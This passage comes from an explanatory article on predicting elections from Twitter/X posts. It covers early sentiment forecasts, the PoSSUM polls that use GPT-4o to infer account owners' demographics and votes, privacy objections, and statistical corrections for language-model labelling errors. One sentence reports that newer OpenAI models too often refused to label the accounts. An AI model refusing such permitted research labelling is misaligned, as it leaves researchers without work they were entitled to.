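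Tweet counts beat the baseline in three elections and lost to it in three, and the German success depended on leaving out the Pirate Party. Sentiment beat the baseline in five elections out of six, a better record than the sceptics imply. But the Irish and Dutch forecasts used polls as well as tweets, so their accuracy is little evidence for tweets alone, and the Senate result was the narrow one above. The other two wins were the French forecasts by Ceron and colleagues, who had people code a sample of posts. Gayo-Avello called these forecasts promising, although they were less accurate than polls, overestimating the far left and underestimating the far right.

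Gayo-Avello's verdict softened. In May 2012, he wrote "No, you cannot predict elections with Twitter" and described its predictive power as "greatly exaggerated". A month later, in a draft of *A meta-analysis of state-of-the-art electoral prediction from Twitter data*, he called it "rather exaggerated". In the published version, after adding the French forecasts, he called it "somewhat exaggerated".

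### A British forecast made before the vote

Five British researchers took up his challenge in 2015. They had been collecting tweets that named parties or their leaders since the previous November, and had gathered 13.9 million. They calculated their forecast on 9 March, and their paper, *140 Characters to Victory?*, is dated 6 May, the day before the general election.

A program scored each tweet from −5 to +5 according to its emotional words. The researchers discarded tweets that scored below −1. They also discarded tweets with more than one search term, because the program could not identify whom the emotion was aimed at. They added up the remaining scores for each party and treated its share of the total as its share of the vote. They also read a sample of 1,000 tweets containing "Labour" or "Greens", and found that only 19.4% of those with "Greens" were about the British party. Most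 of the others were about the Australian Greens. They reduced the totals for Labour and the Greens accordingly.

The seat forecast applied each party's predicted national change since 2010 to every constituency. In Halesowen and Rowley Regis, for example, this cut the Conservatives from 41.2% to 34.4% and Labour from 36.6% to 35.9%. The forecast therefore gave the Conservative seat to Labour, but the Conservatives kept it. The table compares the forecast with the official results for the six largest parties in Great Britain.

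| Party | Vote in 2010 | Forecast vote | Vote in 2015 | Forecast seats | Seats won |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | 36.1% | 29.3% | 36.8% | 285 | 330 |
| Labour | 29.0% | 28.3% | 30.4% | 306 | 232 |
| UKIP | 3.1% | 23.8% | 12.6% | 5 | 1 |
| Liberal Democrat | 23.0% | 4.4% | 7.9% | 21 | 8 |
| SNP | 1.7% | 9.2% | 4.7% | 9 | 56 |
| Green | 1.0% | 2.3% | 3.8% | 1 | 1 |

The Twitter forecast predicted a hung parliament with Labour as the largest party, but the Conservatives won a majority. Conventional polls were wrong that year too, as most final polls had the two main parties level and the Conservatives won by more than six points. Unlike the polls, though, the Twitter forecast also gave the anti-EU party UKIP almost twice its actual vote.

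The forecast for the Scottish National Party (SNP) was too high in votes and far too low in seats. The party stands only in Scotland, which has less than a tenth of the British electorate, so a rise of a few points nationally means a very large rise there. The researchers added only the national change to each Scottish constituency, which was too little for the party to win many of them. They saw before the vote that their SNP seat figure was too low, and explained that only about 1% of tweets had a precise location.

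Across these six parties, the forecast had an average error of 5.05 points, compared with 5.42 for a baseline that repeated the 2010 result. The forecast was published in advance, as the rule required, and it beat the baseline. But nearly half of the baseline's error came from the Liberal Democrats, whose collapse had been obvious in the polls for years. Here too, a bad forecast could still narrowly beat past vote shares.

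### The record since 2013

Later forecasters had better tools than word lists. *Electoral and Public Opinion Forecasts with Social Media Data* (Skoric, Liu and Jaidka, 2020) pooled the errors in published work. Forecasts that used word lists had an average error of 6.4 points across 30 estimates. Those that used machine learning, in which a program learns to recognise sentiment from examples, had an average error of 3.6 points across 74.

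This suggests that crude tools caused some of the early failures, but the comparison is limited because the two groups of estimates do not come from the same elections. Word lists did better than machine learning on another measure. Their forecasts accounted for 69% of the variation in the outcomes, compared with 41% for machine learning, though these figures come from fewer estimates (14 for word lists and 51 for machine learning). An average of published results also leaves out any failures that were never published.

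*A Systematic Review of Predicting Elections Based On Social Media Data* reports that the most common approach, counting tweets or scoring their sentiment, had little success, and that statistical models trained on polls did better. Brito, Silva Filho and Adeodato (2023), in *Stop trying to predict elections only with twitter*, examined nine reviews from 2013 to 2021 and found that almost all of them judged the results no better than chance. The nine reviews are not independent, because reviewers of the same field read many of the same papers.

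Brito and colleagues compare Twitter forecasts with the straw polls that newspapers and magazines ran before 1936. That year the *Literary Digest* received more than two million ballots from people on lists such as telephone directories and car registrations, and predicted that Franklin Roosevelt would lose, but he won in a landslide. The comparison fits because both samples are large but unrepresentative, though the magazine at least asked people how they would vote. Brito and colleagues would still use social media in a statistical model, alongside polls and economic data.

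The habits that Gayo-Avello criticised have persisted. Maruyama and Digiampietri (2026), in *From Digital Data to Electoral Forecasts*, reviewed 80 studies published between 2020 and early 2025. Twitter remained by far the most common platform. Thirty-four studies tried only to identify the winner, and 21 compared their predictions with the result but calculated no measure of error. The reviewers still found no standard way to validate a forecast, and they accepted studies made after the vote into their review.

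They also warn that "accuracy" in this literature can refer to either the labels or the forecast. One study might report that its program labelled 92.9% of texts correctly and that it picked the winner in 28 of 29 states, but a high value for one measure does not guarantee a high value for the other.

### Whether better labels would have helped

Defenders of Twitter forecasts can reply that the sceptics mostly tested poor sentiment tools. In *Can Collective Sentiment Expressed on Twitter Predict Political Elections?*, Chung and Mustafaraj (2011) found the published methods inadequate on another set of election tweets, but they too tested the simple methods of the time. Gayo-Avello conceded the point in 2013, when he called the sentiment tools unnecessarily simple and expected better ones to give much better predictions. More accurate labels, say 90% rather than 40% correct, might still produce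 good forecasts.

The tweets from Massachusetts suggest that more accurate labels would have made the forecast worse. Metaxas and colleagues labelled 1,632 of their 2,259 tweets by hand as for or against a candidate. Their formula gives Coakley 47.4% when applied to the word list's labels for these tweets, almost exactly her actual share of 47.6%. When applied to the hand labels, it gives her 53.6% and a win. The sample is small and includes only people who tweeted once about the race, so the result may not hold for the whole collection.

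In 2008, 86.6% of the users in Gayo-Avello's collection who announced their votes on TwitVote had chosen Obama, who won about 53% of the national vote. Perfect labels for these users would have overstated his support by more than 30 points, while the word list's average error across the whole collection was 13.1 points. People who join an online poll may be unusual even among Twitter users, but in both elections the labelling errors seem to have hidden part of the selection bias. A forecaster with better labels would have to correct that bias by other means.

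## The case for polling X accounts with a language model

Roberto Cerina of the University of Amsterdam and Raymond Duch of the University of Oxford accept that people who post on X differ from people who vote, but they think survey methods can correct for the difference. They describe X as an "imperfect online panel". Survey companies such as YouGov keep panels of volunteers they can question repeatedly, and weight the answers because volunteers are not a random sample. Cerina and Duch want to treat X accounts the same way.

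Tweets don't record their author's age, sex or home state, so a researcher with only a file of tweets can't weight them by these traits. Cerina and Duch therefore count people instead of tweets. For each account, a language model reads the profile and recent tweets, then fills in a survey form on the owner's behalf, with questions about demographics, the last vote and the next one.

Other researchers have tried to do without real people. They describe an imaginary voter to a language model, such as a 50-year-old white woman from Wisconsin, and have it answer as she might. A set of these answers is called a silicon sample. Cerina and Duch object that nobody can tell whether such answers represent the population, because nobody can explain how the model produces them. The answers also miss any change in opinion since the model was trained. A researcher could update the model with new survey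 data, but that would require the poll it was supposed to replace. Real accounts supply new information every day, as their owners react to the campaign.

Cerina put the idea into practice with PoSSUM, which he used for five polls between 15 August and 26 October 2024, during the presidential campaign between Donald Trump and Kamala Harris. To show how it works, we can invent a user named Carol, a nurse in Green Bay, Wisconsin, who posts on X mostly about the Packers, the local football team.

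### Finding people to poll

Cerina draws half of his pool from people who discuss the election. He finds them with one search for tweets from the past seven days that contain any of a list of terms, such as "Kamala", "Trump", "MAGA", "RFK" and "Jill Stein". He excludes tweets by the candidates.

Searching for each candidate separately would overstate support for minor candidates. Suppose there are 100,000 tweets about the candidates, of which 50,000 name Trump, 45,000 Harris, 3,000 Robert F. Kennedy Jr. and 2,000 Jill Stein. A joint search that returns a representative 1,000 of them will include about 20 that name Stein. If we instead run one search per candidate and collect 250 tweets from each, 250 of the 1,000 will name her, so her share of the sample rises from 2% to 25%.

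A joint search preserves each candidate's share of the conversation, which can still be very different from their share of the vote. It would not have helped with Germany's Pirate Party, because the party's supporters did dominate political Twitter. Cerina suspects that naming minor candidates in the search is one reason his polls overestimated Kennedy and another outsider, Cornel West.

The other half of the pool comes from trending topics, the subjects many people on X are discussing at the moment. Cerina picks some at random and divides the remaining tweets equally among them. If the political search may return 1,000 tweets and he picks 20 topics, each topic contributes up to 50. These searches are meant to reach people who seldom discuss politics, although a debate or party convention can also trend. Cerina admits that the equal split is arbitrary and says he kept it because it worked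 well in the United States. Carol enters the pool because "Packers" is trending and she has complained about a referee.

### Filters and quotas

Cerina then skips people whom the poll has already covered within a set period, such as 30 days, and people whose profile location is blank. For the remaining accounts, the language model receives the profile and usually a single tweet. It first classifies the owner as a real person or something else, such as a company or a bot, and then identifies the state where the owner lives. Cerina keeps Americans whose state is unclear and discards people who live abroad. Carol, whose profile lists "Green Bay", passes these checks, but a Packers account run by a radio station would fail because its owner is not a person.

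Cerina next sets quotas for how many people of each kind the poll should include. He divides American adults by sex, age, income, ethnicity and vote in 2020, and works out how many people with each combination a random sample would contain. The model guesses these characteristics for each account, and Cerina keeps the account only if its group still has room. In a snapshot from a poll with a target of 1,500 people, he wanted six white women aged 45 to 54 who had household incomes of $75,000 to $100,000 and had voted for Joe Biden, and he had found all six. He also wanted two black men over 65 with incomes under $25,000 who had voted for Biden, and had found none.

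The model has to place Carol in one of these groups using only her profile and a remark about a referee. Suppose it correctly guesses her sex, age, ethnicity and income, which match those of the six women. Cerina then rejects her if the model guesses that she voted for Biden, because that group is full, but may include her if it guesses Trump. Her place in the poll therefore depends on a guess about her past vote, for which the model has almost no evidence.

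Cerina left education out of the quotas and the weighting. In early trials the model seemed to exaggerate the link between lacking a degree and supporting Trump, so he used income instead. He later regretted not comparing the two properly.

### Filling in the form

Suppose the model guesses Trump and Carol gets into the sample. Cerina then pays to download her latest tweets. He takes the last 20 from people he found through the political search and the last 40 from those he found through trending topics, who say less about politics. Most of Carol's are about football. In a few she complains about grocery prices, and in one she mentions that she hasn't voted since 2016.

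The model fills in the whole form again using the longer record, and the new answers replace the old ones. The answer for Carol's 2020 vote changes from Trump to not having voted, so she no longer belongs to the group whose quota she was selected to fill. The form can also cover marital status, trust in other people and attention to the election.

The model has to explain each answer before choosing it, because what it writes first affects what follows, and an explanation written afterwards would only justify the choice. Earlier answers also affect later ones, so Cerina recommends shuffling the questions to average out these effects over many accounts. He also spells out the possible answers at length, because he found that the model tends to choose the most neutral or most common category when it is uncertain.

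Small changes in a prompt's wording can change the model's answers, and Cerina had no strong reason to prefer one wording for the voting questions. He therefore used four versions and took the most common answer, breaking ties at random. The table shows how this might work for Carol's 2024 vote.

| Version | What the model has to go on besides the account | Carol's vote |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | One standard list of candidates for everyone | Stays at home |
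| Moderately informative | The candidates on the ballot in Wisconsin | Trump |
| Highly informative | The Wisconsin ballot and the state's 2020 results | Trump |
| Joint | The standard list, and its own answers about her age, income and so on | Trump |

Carol is labelled a Trump voter by three to one. But she has never mentioned Trump, and two of the versions encourage the model to fall back on how her state or people like her usually vote. Cerina intends this, because he expects the extra information to keep the labels in line with known voting patterns, much as pollsters adjust a sample to match the last election result. For someone who never discusses politics, however, the label then reflects how others vote more than her own views.

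To see how often this happens, Cerina has the model score each answer from 0 (the account contains clear evidence) to 100 (it contains none). He calls scores above 80 highly speculative. Of the 4,982 people in the five polls, 2,814 had at least one highly speculative answer among those used for weighting. He kept these people because leaving them out made the estimates worse. He takes this as a sign that the model's guesses contain useful information, though he attributes part of the difference to the smaller sample.

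Carol's form becomes one row in a table of about 1,000. Cerina weights the table by multilevel regression and post-stratification (MrP), which estimates how each group of adults would vote and then averages those estimates according to each group's share of the population. MrP also produces estimates for groups whose quotas he could not fill. Not voting is one of the possible answers, so the same model estimates turnout. Estimates for states with few accounts depend heavily on data from other states. In *The 2024 US Presidential Election PoSSUM Poll*, Cerina and Duch (2024) call their early estimate for Maine implausible and concede that it came from four people.

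### The earlier study of 2020

Cerina and Duch first tried the approach on the 2020 election, in a study whose final version appeared in *Royal Society Open Science* (Cerina and Duch, 2026). From July to election day, they collected tweets containing "Trump" or "Biden", searching around the centre of each congressional district to cover the whole country. They gathered 3,019,184 English tweets from 492,539 accounts.

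They drew two samples from this collection. For the smaller one, they picked 4,459 accounts, choosing at random each day during October 2020 from those that had already tweeted at least ten times. The larger sample contained all 30,154 accounts with at least five tweets during the campaign and at least one in its last month. Comparing the two let them test whether it is better to know more about each person or to have more people. The smaller sample gave better estimates. They attribute this to the model labelling badly when it has little text.

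| | 2020 study | PoSSUM polls in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Language model | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4o |
| Search | "Trump" or "Biden" | All candidates jointly, plus trending topics |
| Accounts | 4,459 and 30,154 | 4,982 over five polls |
| Minimum or number of tweets per account | At least 10, or at least 5 | Last 20 or 40 |
| Quotas | None | Sex, age, income, ethnicity and past vote |
| Estimates published | After the election | During the campaign |

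The two 2020 prompts were simpler. One extracted the person's state from their profile location, and the other covered everything else. Cerina and Duch kept them apart because the location is usually reliable and they did not want guesses about the person to interfere with it. They shuffled the remaining questions because a model that has just written "highly educated" may be more likely to write "Democrat" next, regardless of what is in the tweets. They also paid 2,492 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, to label accounts from the smaller sample. The model's labels agreed with theirs more often than chance on most questions, but not on education.

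The 2020 study has two weaknesses as a test of the idea. Its weighting included a correction based on national polling averages, so the estimates were not independent of conventional polls. GPT-3.5's training data also ran to September 2021, ten months after the election. Cerina and Duch agree that knowledge of the result probably affected the labels. They doubt that it explains their success, because the model labelled one account at a time and would have had to infer that its labels would be added up. But the result could affect the labels without that inference, since a model trained on reports that Biden won Georgia could favour Biden whenever an account from Georgia is hard to label.

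The 2024 polls are a better test because the result could not have been in the model's training data. Cerina used a version of GPT-4o whose training data ended in October 2023, when Biden was still running. He kept using it after OpenAI released newer versions because they refused to label the accounts too often. The drawback of the early cut-off was that the training data also missed Kennedy's endorsement of Trump in August 2024. Cerina thinks the model may have kept treating Kennedy as a serious contender after many voters had stopped doing so.

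### Why the old failures might not recur

Cerina and Duch blame earlier failures partly on how researchers assembled their samples and handled them afterwards. PoSSUM addresses several of the faults that the sceptics listed. It counts each person once per poll, filters out bots and organisations, and can recognise an attack on a candidate as an attack. It also adjusts for several characteristics at once. In his study of the 2008 election, Gayo-Avello could adjust only for age, and doing so barely helped. The most important addition is probably past vote, because it is the best single predictor of how someone will vote next time. If X has too many former Trump voters, the weighting can reduce their influence, provided the model has identified them correctly.

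Cerina and Duch also met the demand for forecasts before the vote, publishing their article on the first two polls on 15 October 2024, three weeks before the election. The polls had Trump leading Harris 47.2% to 46.4% in August and Harris leading 47.6% to 46.8% in September. Cerina and Duch described both estimates as close to those of other polls.

Cerina and Duch add that conventional polls have problems of their own. Fewer than 10% of people respond to traditional telephone polls, and those who do may misreport their intentions. People are not asked anything when a language model reads their tweets, so they cannot refuse to answer or be influenced by a question's wording. They may still post opinions they do not hold to fit in with their friends. Cerina and Duch think this is rare, and cite a Pew Research Center finding that 70% of American social media users never or rarely post about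 political or social issues. That finding does not show that those who post more often are sincere.

Cerina and Duch worry less about bots than the sceptics did. They cite estimates, made before Twitter was renamed X, that 9% to 15% of its active accounts were bots, and say that online surveys have a similar share of bogus respondents. They worry more about text written by language models, because it is increasingly hard to tell from a person's. Some people argue that such text does no harm if the bots posting it imitate public opinion well. Cerina and Duch reject that argument because nobody has reason to expect a bot to react to events as voters do, and they make no strong claim that their method will keep working.

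Cerina and Duch also expect the method to work only for opinions that people express online. They think it would fail for taboo subjects and for dull ones, such as which brand of razor people prefer. American elections suit it unusually well, because X has so much political discussion and the census provides detailed population figures. Even there, the weighting can succeed only if people on X vote like people of the same kind who are not on X, and Cerina and Duch acknowledge that this may not be true.

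### Cost and consent

Twitter charged Cerina and Duch nothing for the three million tweets they collected in 2020. At the price Cerina paid in 2024, the same tweets would cost about $30,000. The quotas and filters keep the cost down, because he downloads a person's history only after deciding that the poll needs that person. Cerina and Duch estimate that the tweets for one PoSSUM poll cost around $200, or about 20 cents per person.

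The people in the sample do not know that they are in it, so they cannot refuse the way someone can hang up on a telephone poll. Carol chose to tweet about football and grocery prices in public, but she did not agree to let a researcher record her probable income, ethnicity and vote. According to the Council of Europe's *Right to Privacy and Data Protection*, political opinions are a special category of personal data that needs heightened protection, and anyone who collects voters' preferences should collect only what the purpose requires.

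Mainz, Sønderholm and Uhrenfeldt (2022), in *Artificial intelligence and the secret ballot*, argue that the secret ballot now protects voters much less well from punishment or ostracism, because someone with enough data can infer many voters' choices. They mean vast amounts of data about each person, far more than 40 tweets. But the objection grows stronger as the labels become more accurate, and PoSSUM needs accurate labels. It publishes its results as totals, which identify nobody, so the risk lies mainly in the table of individual accounts behind them.

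In *The democratic ethics of artificially intelligent polling* (2025), Cerina and Rouméas consider the privacy objection and the danger that someone could deliberately bias such polls to influence voters. They conclude that the polls' ability to make very detailed predictions could be good for democracy.

### Three tests

PoSSUM was partly a response to an anonymous reviewer of the earlier study, who wrote that that study's model "does not learn, not from people, and not now". Cerina turned this criticism into three tests that a credible poll of this kind should pass.

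- **It learns something new.** Cerina claims strong evidence for this, because the final poll got the direction of change since 2020 right for every group except people over 65.
- **It matches human answers.** He claims moderate evidence, because for most groups the outcome fell within the range that the poll treated as plausible.
- **It follows change over time.** He calls the result inconclusive, since he had only five small polls to compare with the movement in other polls.

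Overall, he claims that PoSSUM measures public opinion as well as traditional polls do. Cerina and Duch make a similar claim for the 2020 study, whose estimates they consider comparable to those of the polling website FiveThirtyEight.

The test of matching human answers is weaker than its name suggests. A small poll has a wide range of plausible results, which makes the test easier to pass. Official results also don't show how each age or ethnic group voted, so Cerina had to use other polls as the standard for these groups. The main weakness is that the test compares totals, and mistakes about individuals can cancel out in a total. Nobody asked the owners of the 4,982 accounts how they meant to vote. Cerina proposes that future work check the labels directly by finding survey respondents who have X accounts, having the model label the accounts, and counting how often it disagrees with what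 the respondents said.

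## The case for correcting labels against human coding

Cerina's proposed check would show how often the model is wrong. A group of statisticians and political scientists would also use such a check to correct the total. They regard a language model as an imperfect measuring instrument, like a medical test that gives some healthy people a positive result. Someone who knows how often the test fails can still estimate how many people are ill. Similarly, they argue, researchers can draw conclusions from a model's labels if people code a random sample of the same tweets, because the sample shows how far the labels distort the total.

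The coders first need a definition of each label. Halterman and Keith, in *What is a protest anyway?*, point out that human coders would ask what counts as a protest, while a language model will classify texts as protests even if nobody has defined the word. In an election study, the definition of support for candidate A has to specify whether a tweet that only mocks A's opponent counts.

### Why an accurate model can give a wrong total

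In the made-up election from the start, the model turned 52% support among posters into 56.4%. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose that each person posted one tweet. The model's sensitivity, the share of true supporters it labels as supporters, is 90%. Its specificity, the share of non-supporters it labels as non-supporters, is 80%. If p is the true share of supporters, then:

observed share = sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p)

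With p at 52%, this gives 0.90 × 0.52 + 0.20 × 0.48 = 0.468 + 0.096, or 56.4%.

The model labels 85.2% of the tweets correctly, but that figure is a poor guide to the total number of supporters, which depends on how the mistakes divide between supporters it missed and others it wrongly counted as supporters. The table shows four models that each make 148 mistakes in 1,000 tweets.

| Supporters missed | False supporters | Accuracy | Total for A (true share 52%) |
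|---|---|---|---|
| 148 | 0 | 85.2% | 37.2% |
| 74 | 74 | 85.2% | 52.0% |
| 52 | 96 | 85.2% | 56.4% |
| 0 | 148 | 85.2% | 66.8% |

The formula also shows how much labelling errors shrink a change in opinion. With these error rates it simplifies to 0.20 + 0.70 × p, so a true swing of 4 points appears as 2.8 points. *Beyond survivorship bias* (2026), a paper on drug discovery, proves the general rule that the measured difference equals the true difference multiplied by sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, if the error rates are the same on both sides of the comparison.

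The size of the error also depends on the true share. This model estimates A's share correctly when it is two thirds, because the number of supporters the model misses then equals the number of others it wrongly counts as supporters. Below two thirds, it overstates A's share, and by more as the share falls. If it had the same error rates for a party with 5% support, it would put that party at 23.5%.

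### Inverting the formula

A researcher who knows both error rates can run the calculation backwards:

p = (observed share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In the example, this is (0.564 − 0.20) / 0.70, which again gives 52%. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests, and researchers now apply it to language models. *AraCrypto-ML* (2026), a study of Arabic Facebook posts about cryptocurrency, used it on labels for each post's purpose. The model marked 23.9% of the posts as promotional, and the correction lowered that share to 15.0%.

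The correction works badly when the model is inaccurate. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that it becomes unstable as the denominator approaches zero. A model with 60% sensitivity and 50% specificity has a denominator of 0.1, so any error in the observed share becomes ten times as large. The corrected share can also be negative. If the model in the earlier example labelled 18% of tweets as supporting a minor party, the corrected share would be about −3%. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which used the correction on reviews of scientific papers, sets negative results to zero.

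Nobody knows the error rates exactly, so the researcher must estimate them from tweets that people have coded. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) gives a formula for the resulting uncertainty. If people code 1,000 randomly chosen tweets, the example's corrected share has a 95% margin of error of about ±3.1 points, the same as reporting the human codes alone. The inversion is more useful when a researcher already has reliable error rates from an earlier set of tweets and can apply them to a new one.

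### Prediction-powered inference

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, describe a correction that makes better use of the coded tweets. It skips the error rates and measures the distortion of the total directly. For a share or any other average, the formula is:

corrected share = average model label for all tweets + average of (human code − model label) for the coded tweets

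Both the human code and the model label are 1 for a supporter and 0 for anyone else. Suppose the model labels 100,000 tweets, 56.4% of them as 1, and people code a random 1,000 of these tweets. In a typical coded sample, the code and the label match on 852 tweets, and the model labels 52 supporters as 0 and 96 non-supporters as 1. The human code minus the model label then averages (52 − 96) / 1,000, or −4.4 points. Adding this to 56.4% gives a corrected share of 52.0%.

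The margin of error is about ±2.4 points, compared with ±3.1 from the human codes alone. It is smaller because the 1,000 human-coded tweets are used only to estimate the gap between the model's label and the human code, which is zero for 85% of them. Estimating A's support directly from the human codes is less precise because they split almost evenly between 0 and 1. People would have to code about 1,700 tweets to get ±2.4 points without the model.

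The corrected share is right on average however bad the model is, because the human-coded sample measures the bias in the model's labels. A worse model only widens the margin of error. But the coded tweets must come from the same population as the rest, which a random draw ensures. A researcher who codes only the clearest tweets, or only those with many retweets, will measure the bias on those tweets rather than on the whole collection.

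A later version, PPI++, multiplies the contribution of the model's labels by a weight that depends on how closely they follow the human codes. The best weight in the example is about 0.71, which narrows the margin to ±2.2 points.

In *PPI is the Difference Estimator*, Mozer (2026) shows that the PPI formula for estimating an average is identical to one that survey statisticians published in 1976, and complains that the machine-learning literature does not fully acknowledge this. Angelopoulos and colleagues did name the older formula in their paper, so the complaint applies better to later papers. More usefully, Mozer points out that survey statisticians have spent fifty years working out how such corrections fail.

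### When the errors change during a campaign

A change in the model's error rate matters especially to anyone tracking opinion, because it can look like a change in support. Suppose A's opponents become more sarcastic in October, and the model mistakes 25% of them for supporters, up from 20%. Support for A among the people posting stays at 52%, but the share labelled as supporters rises from 56.4% to 58.8%. The next table compares three ways of correcting that share.

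| Method | September | October | Apparent change |
|---|---|---|---|
| True share among posters | 52.0% | 52.0% | 0 |
| Uncorrected labels | 56.4% | 58.8% | +2.4 |
| Inversion with September's error rates | 52.0% | 55.4% | +3.4 |
| One average gap for both months | 50.8% | 53.2% | +2.4 |
| A separate gap for each month | 52.0% | 52.0% | 0 |

Correcting with out-of-date error rates is worse than not correcting at all, because the inversion counts the new mistakes as new supporters and magnifies them. Pooling the coded tweets from both months leaves the false swing unchanged. Mozer proves this for experiments that compare two groups, and adds that coding more tweets does not help, since the bias comes from using one correction where two are needed. The errors can also change when a company updates its model without notice. Cerina avoided that problem in 2024 by using the same version of GPT-4o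 for all five polls.

Correcting each month separately removes the false swing, but it requires a new coded sample every month. With 1,000 coded tweets in each sample, the change between two months has a margin of error of about ±3.4 points, so a real swing of 4 points would barely exceed it. A researcher who wanted the daily figures O'Connor's team hoped for would need a new coded sample every day.

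Weighting raises the same problem. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* notes that if some content counts for more in the total and is also harder to label, error rates from an unweighted sample will give the wrong correction. Someone who gives extra weight to the few pensioners on X therefore has to know how well the model labels their tweets.

### Design-based supervised learning

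Political scientists usually want more than a single percentage. They may ask whether women support A more than men do after accounting for age and state. Answering this requires a regression, a statistical model that relates an outcome to several characteristics at once. In *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023) developed design-based supervised learning (DSL) for such analyses.

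DSL begins with a statistical model that predicts the human code from the language model's label and anything else known about the text. To keep the prediction from fitting the coded texts too closely, the method splits them into groups and predicts each group from the others. It then gives every text a corrected value:

corrected value = prediction + (human code − prediction) / probability of coding the text

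The second part applies only to texts that people coded. In the example, people code 1% of the tweets, so the method multiplies each gap by 100. If the prediction is the model's label, a false supporter gets a value of 1 + (0 − 1) / 0.01, or −99, and a missed supporter gets 100. Together, the 96 values of −99 and 52 values of 100 lower the average of 100,000 tweets by 4.4 points, the same correction as before, although neither value makes sense for a single tweet. The researcher can put the corrected values into a regression as if they were true labels.

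Some texts can be more likely to be chosen for human coding than others, as long as the researcher knows each text's chance and none is zero. For example, people could code one in twenty of the tweets that name a small party and one in two hundred of the rest. Dividing by each tweet's chance of being coded then keeps the small party from counting too much.

Egami and colleagues first simulated labels that were 90% accurate and used them in a regression without correction. The resulting 95% intervals contained the true value only 40% of the time, instead of 95%. They then estimated the share of texts in each category for 17 real datasets. On misinformation, the language model was 77.6% accurate but its estimated share was off by 9.0 points, although an earlier evaluation had suggested that 70% accuracy might be enough for some estimates of this kind. On two other tasks with three categories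 each, the model was about 40% accurate, but the average error in the shares was 10.6 points on one and 24.7 on the other.

With 100 human codes per dataset, DSL removed almost all of this bias. The gain over using the 100 human codes alone was smaller. On misinformation, DSL reduced the typical error (root mean squared error) from 5.0 points to 4.3. On a toxicity task, where the model was only 56.6% accurate, DSL reduced it from 5.0 to 4.9. The human codes therefore mainly prevented large errors, while the language model added a little precision.

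### Wrong conclusions from the choice of model and prompt

Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, measured what happens when researchers skip the correction. They define "LLM hacking" as reaching a wrong conclusion because of the choice of model and prompt, on purpose or by accident. They took 37 labelling tasks from published social science, including several on tweets, and had 18 models label the texts with at least five prompts per task, which produced 13 million labels.

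They then tested 2,361 hypotheses about differences between two groups of texts, such as whether tweets containing "Trump" are more likely than others to present content moderation as a problem. They ran each test once with human codes and once with each set of model labels. A conclusion counted as wrong if the model labels showed a statistically significant difference where the human codes showed none, missed a difference that the human codes showed, or reversed its direction.

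The overall risk of a wrong conclusion ranged from 31% for the best models to 50% for the smallest. Random labels would have had a risk of 53%. The overall risk is the average of how often a model found a difference that did not exist and how often it missed or reversed one that did. GPT-4o, the best model, found a difference in 26% of the cases where there was none. Where there was one, it missed it 32% of the time and reversed it 4% of the time. On some tasks, even models that scored above 93% on a standard measure of accuracy had a risk above 50%.

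A researcher could easily cheat by choosing which model and prompt to use. For 94% of the hypotheses where there was no difference, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a significant one, and for 68% of those where there was a difference, at least one combination reversed it. These figures are less surprising given that there were at least 90 combinations to choose from and even a sound test gives a false positive 5% of the time. But even when the choice was restricted to the seven best models, a false difference could be found in 70% of cases.

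The study is indirect evidence about election forecasts, because it tested differences between groups, not the accuracy of a percentage. It is most relevant to claims such as that women's tweets favour A more than men's, or that support rose after a debate. It may overstate the risk from newer models, since it tested models from 2025 or earlier and the risk fell as models became more capable, though by less among the largest. It may also understate the risk, because the researchers discarded texts on which the human coders disagreed, which removed many of the most ambiguous ones.

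Anyone who forecasts an election after the vote can choose the models and prompts as well as the dates and search terms. Baumann and colleagues recommend registering the models and prompts in advance and reporting the results from all of them. Thomas, Gligoric and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, propose registering the analysis for a model that has not been released yet, so that nobody can try prompts on it first.

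### How many tweets people have to code

Baumann's team also tested 21 ways of using human codes to reduce the risk. Adding some human codes to the model's labels without a correction gave a false positive rate of 30% to 38%. With 100 human codes, confidence-driven inference, a method related to DSL, reduced this to about 5%, the rate a sound test should have. But the corrected tests missed many more real differences. In the worst case, their miss rate was 60 percentage points higher than that of the uncorrected mixture.

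On average, the best strategy was to discard the model's labels. Using 1,000 human codes alone reduced the overall risk to about 20%, lower than any of the corrections achieved. This seems to contradict the example, where the model's labels narrowed the margin from ±3.1 to ±2.4 points, but the difference may be partly due to the size of the datasets. None had more than about 10,000 texts after sampling, and the 1,000 human codes could make up as much as 70% of a dataset, so the model's labels could add little. A forecaster with 100,000 tweets has more to gain from them.

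*Benchmarking Debiasing Methods for LLM-based Parameter Estimates* (Audinet de Pieuchon, Daoud and colleagues, 2025) compared two corrections, prediction-powered inference and design-based supervised learning (DSL), on four datasets and found them unstable with fewer than 200 expert labels. Above that, prediction-powered inference consistently beat the expert labels alone. DSL usually did better still, but on a misinformation dataset it did worse than the expert labels alone, and the researchers could not find out why.

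Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Lunch*, question the claim that PPI++ always improves on human codes alone. That guarantee holds only for large samples, but people most want the method when they have few codes. A small sample gives a poor estimate of how good the model is, and so of how much weight its labels should get. For data that follow a bell curve, PPI++ improves on the human codes only if their correlation with the model's labels exceeds 1/√(n − 2), where n is the number of coded items. That threshold is 0.24 for 20 items and 0.03 for 1,000. The formula is different for tweets labelled 0 or 1, but the correlation in the example is about 0.71, so the objection matters little to a forecaster with 1,000 coded tweets. It matters more to one who has only 20 for each of fifty states.

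A subtler mistake is to use the same coded tweets to write the prompt and to correct the model's labels. In a simulation in *Statistical Optimality of Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026), researchers fitted the predictor to 200 labelled cases and then corrected it with the same 200. Their 95% intervals contained the true value only 87.1% of the time, and splitting the cases raised this to 94.0%. A forecaster who rewrites a prompt until the model's labels match the coded tweets may have the same problem, because the model will seem more accurate on those tweets than it is on the rest. The forecaster can avoid this by using some coded tweets to write the prompt and others for the correction.

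### Mistakes in the human codes

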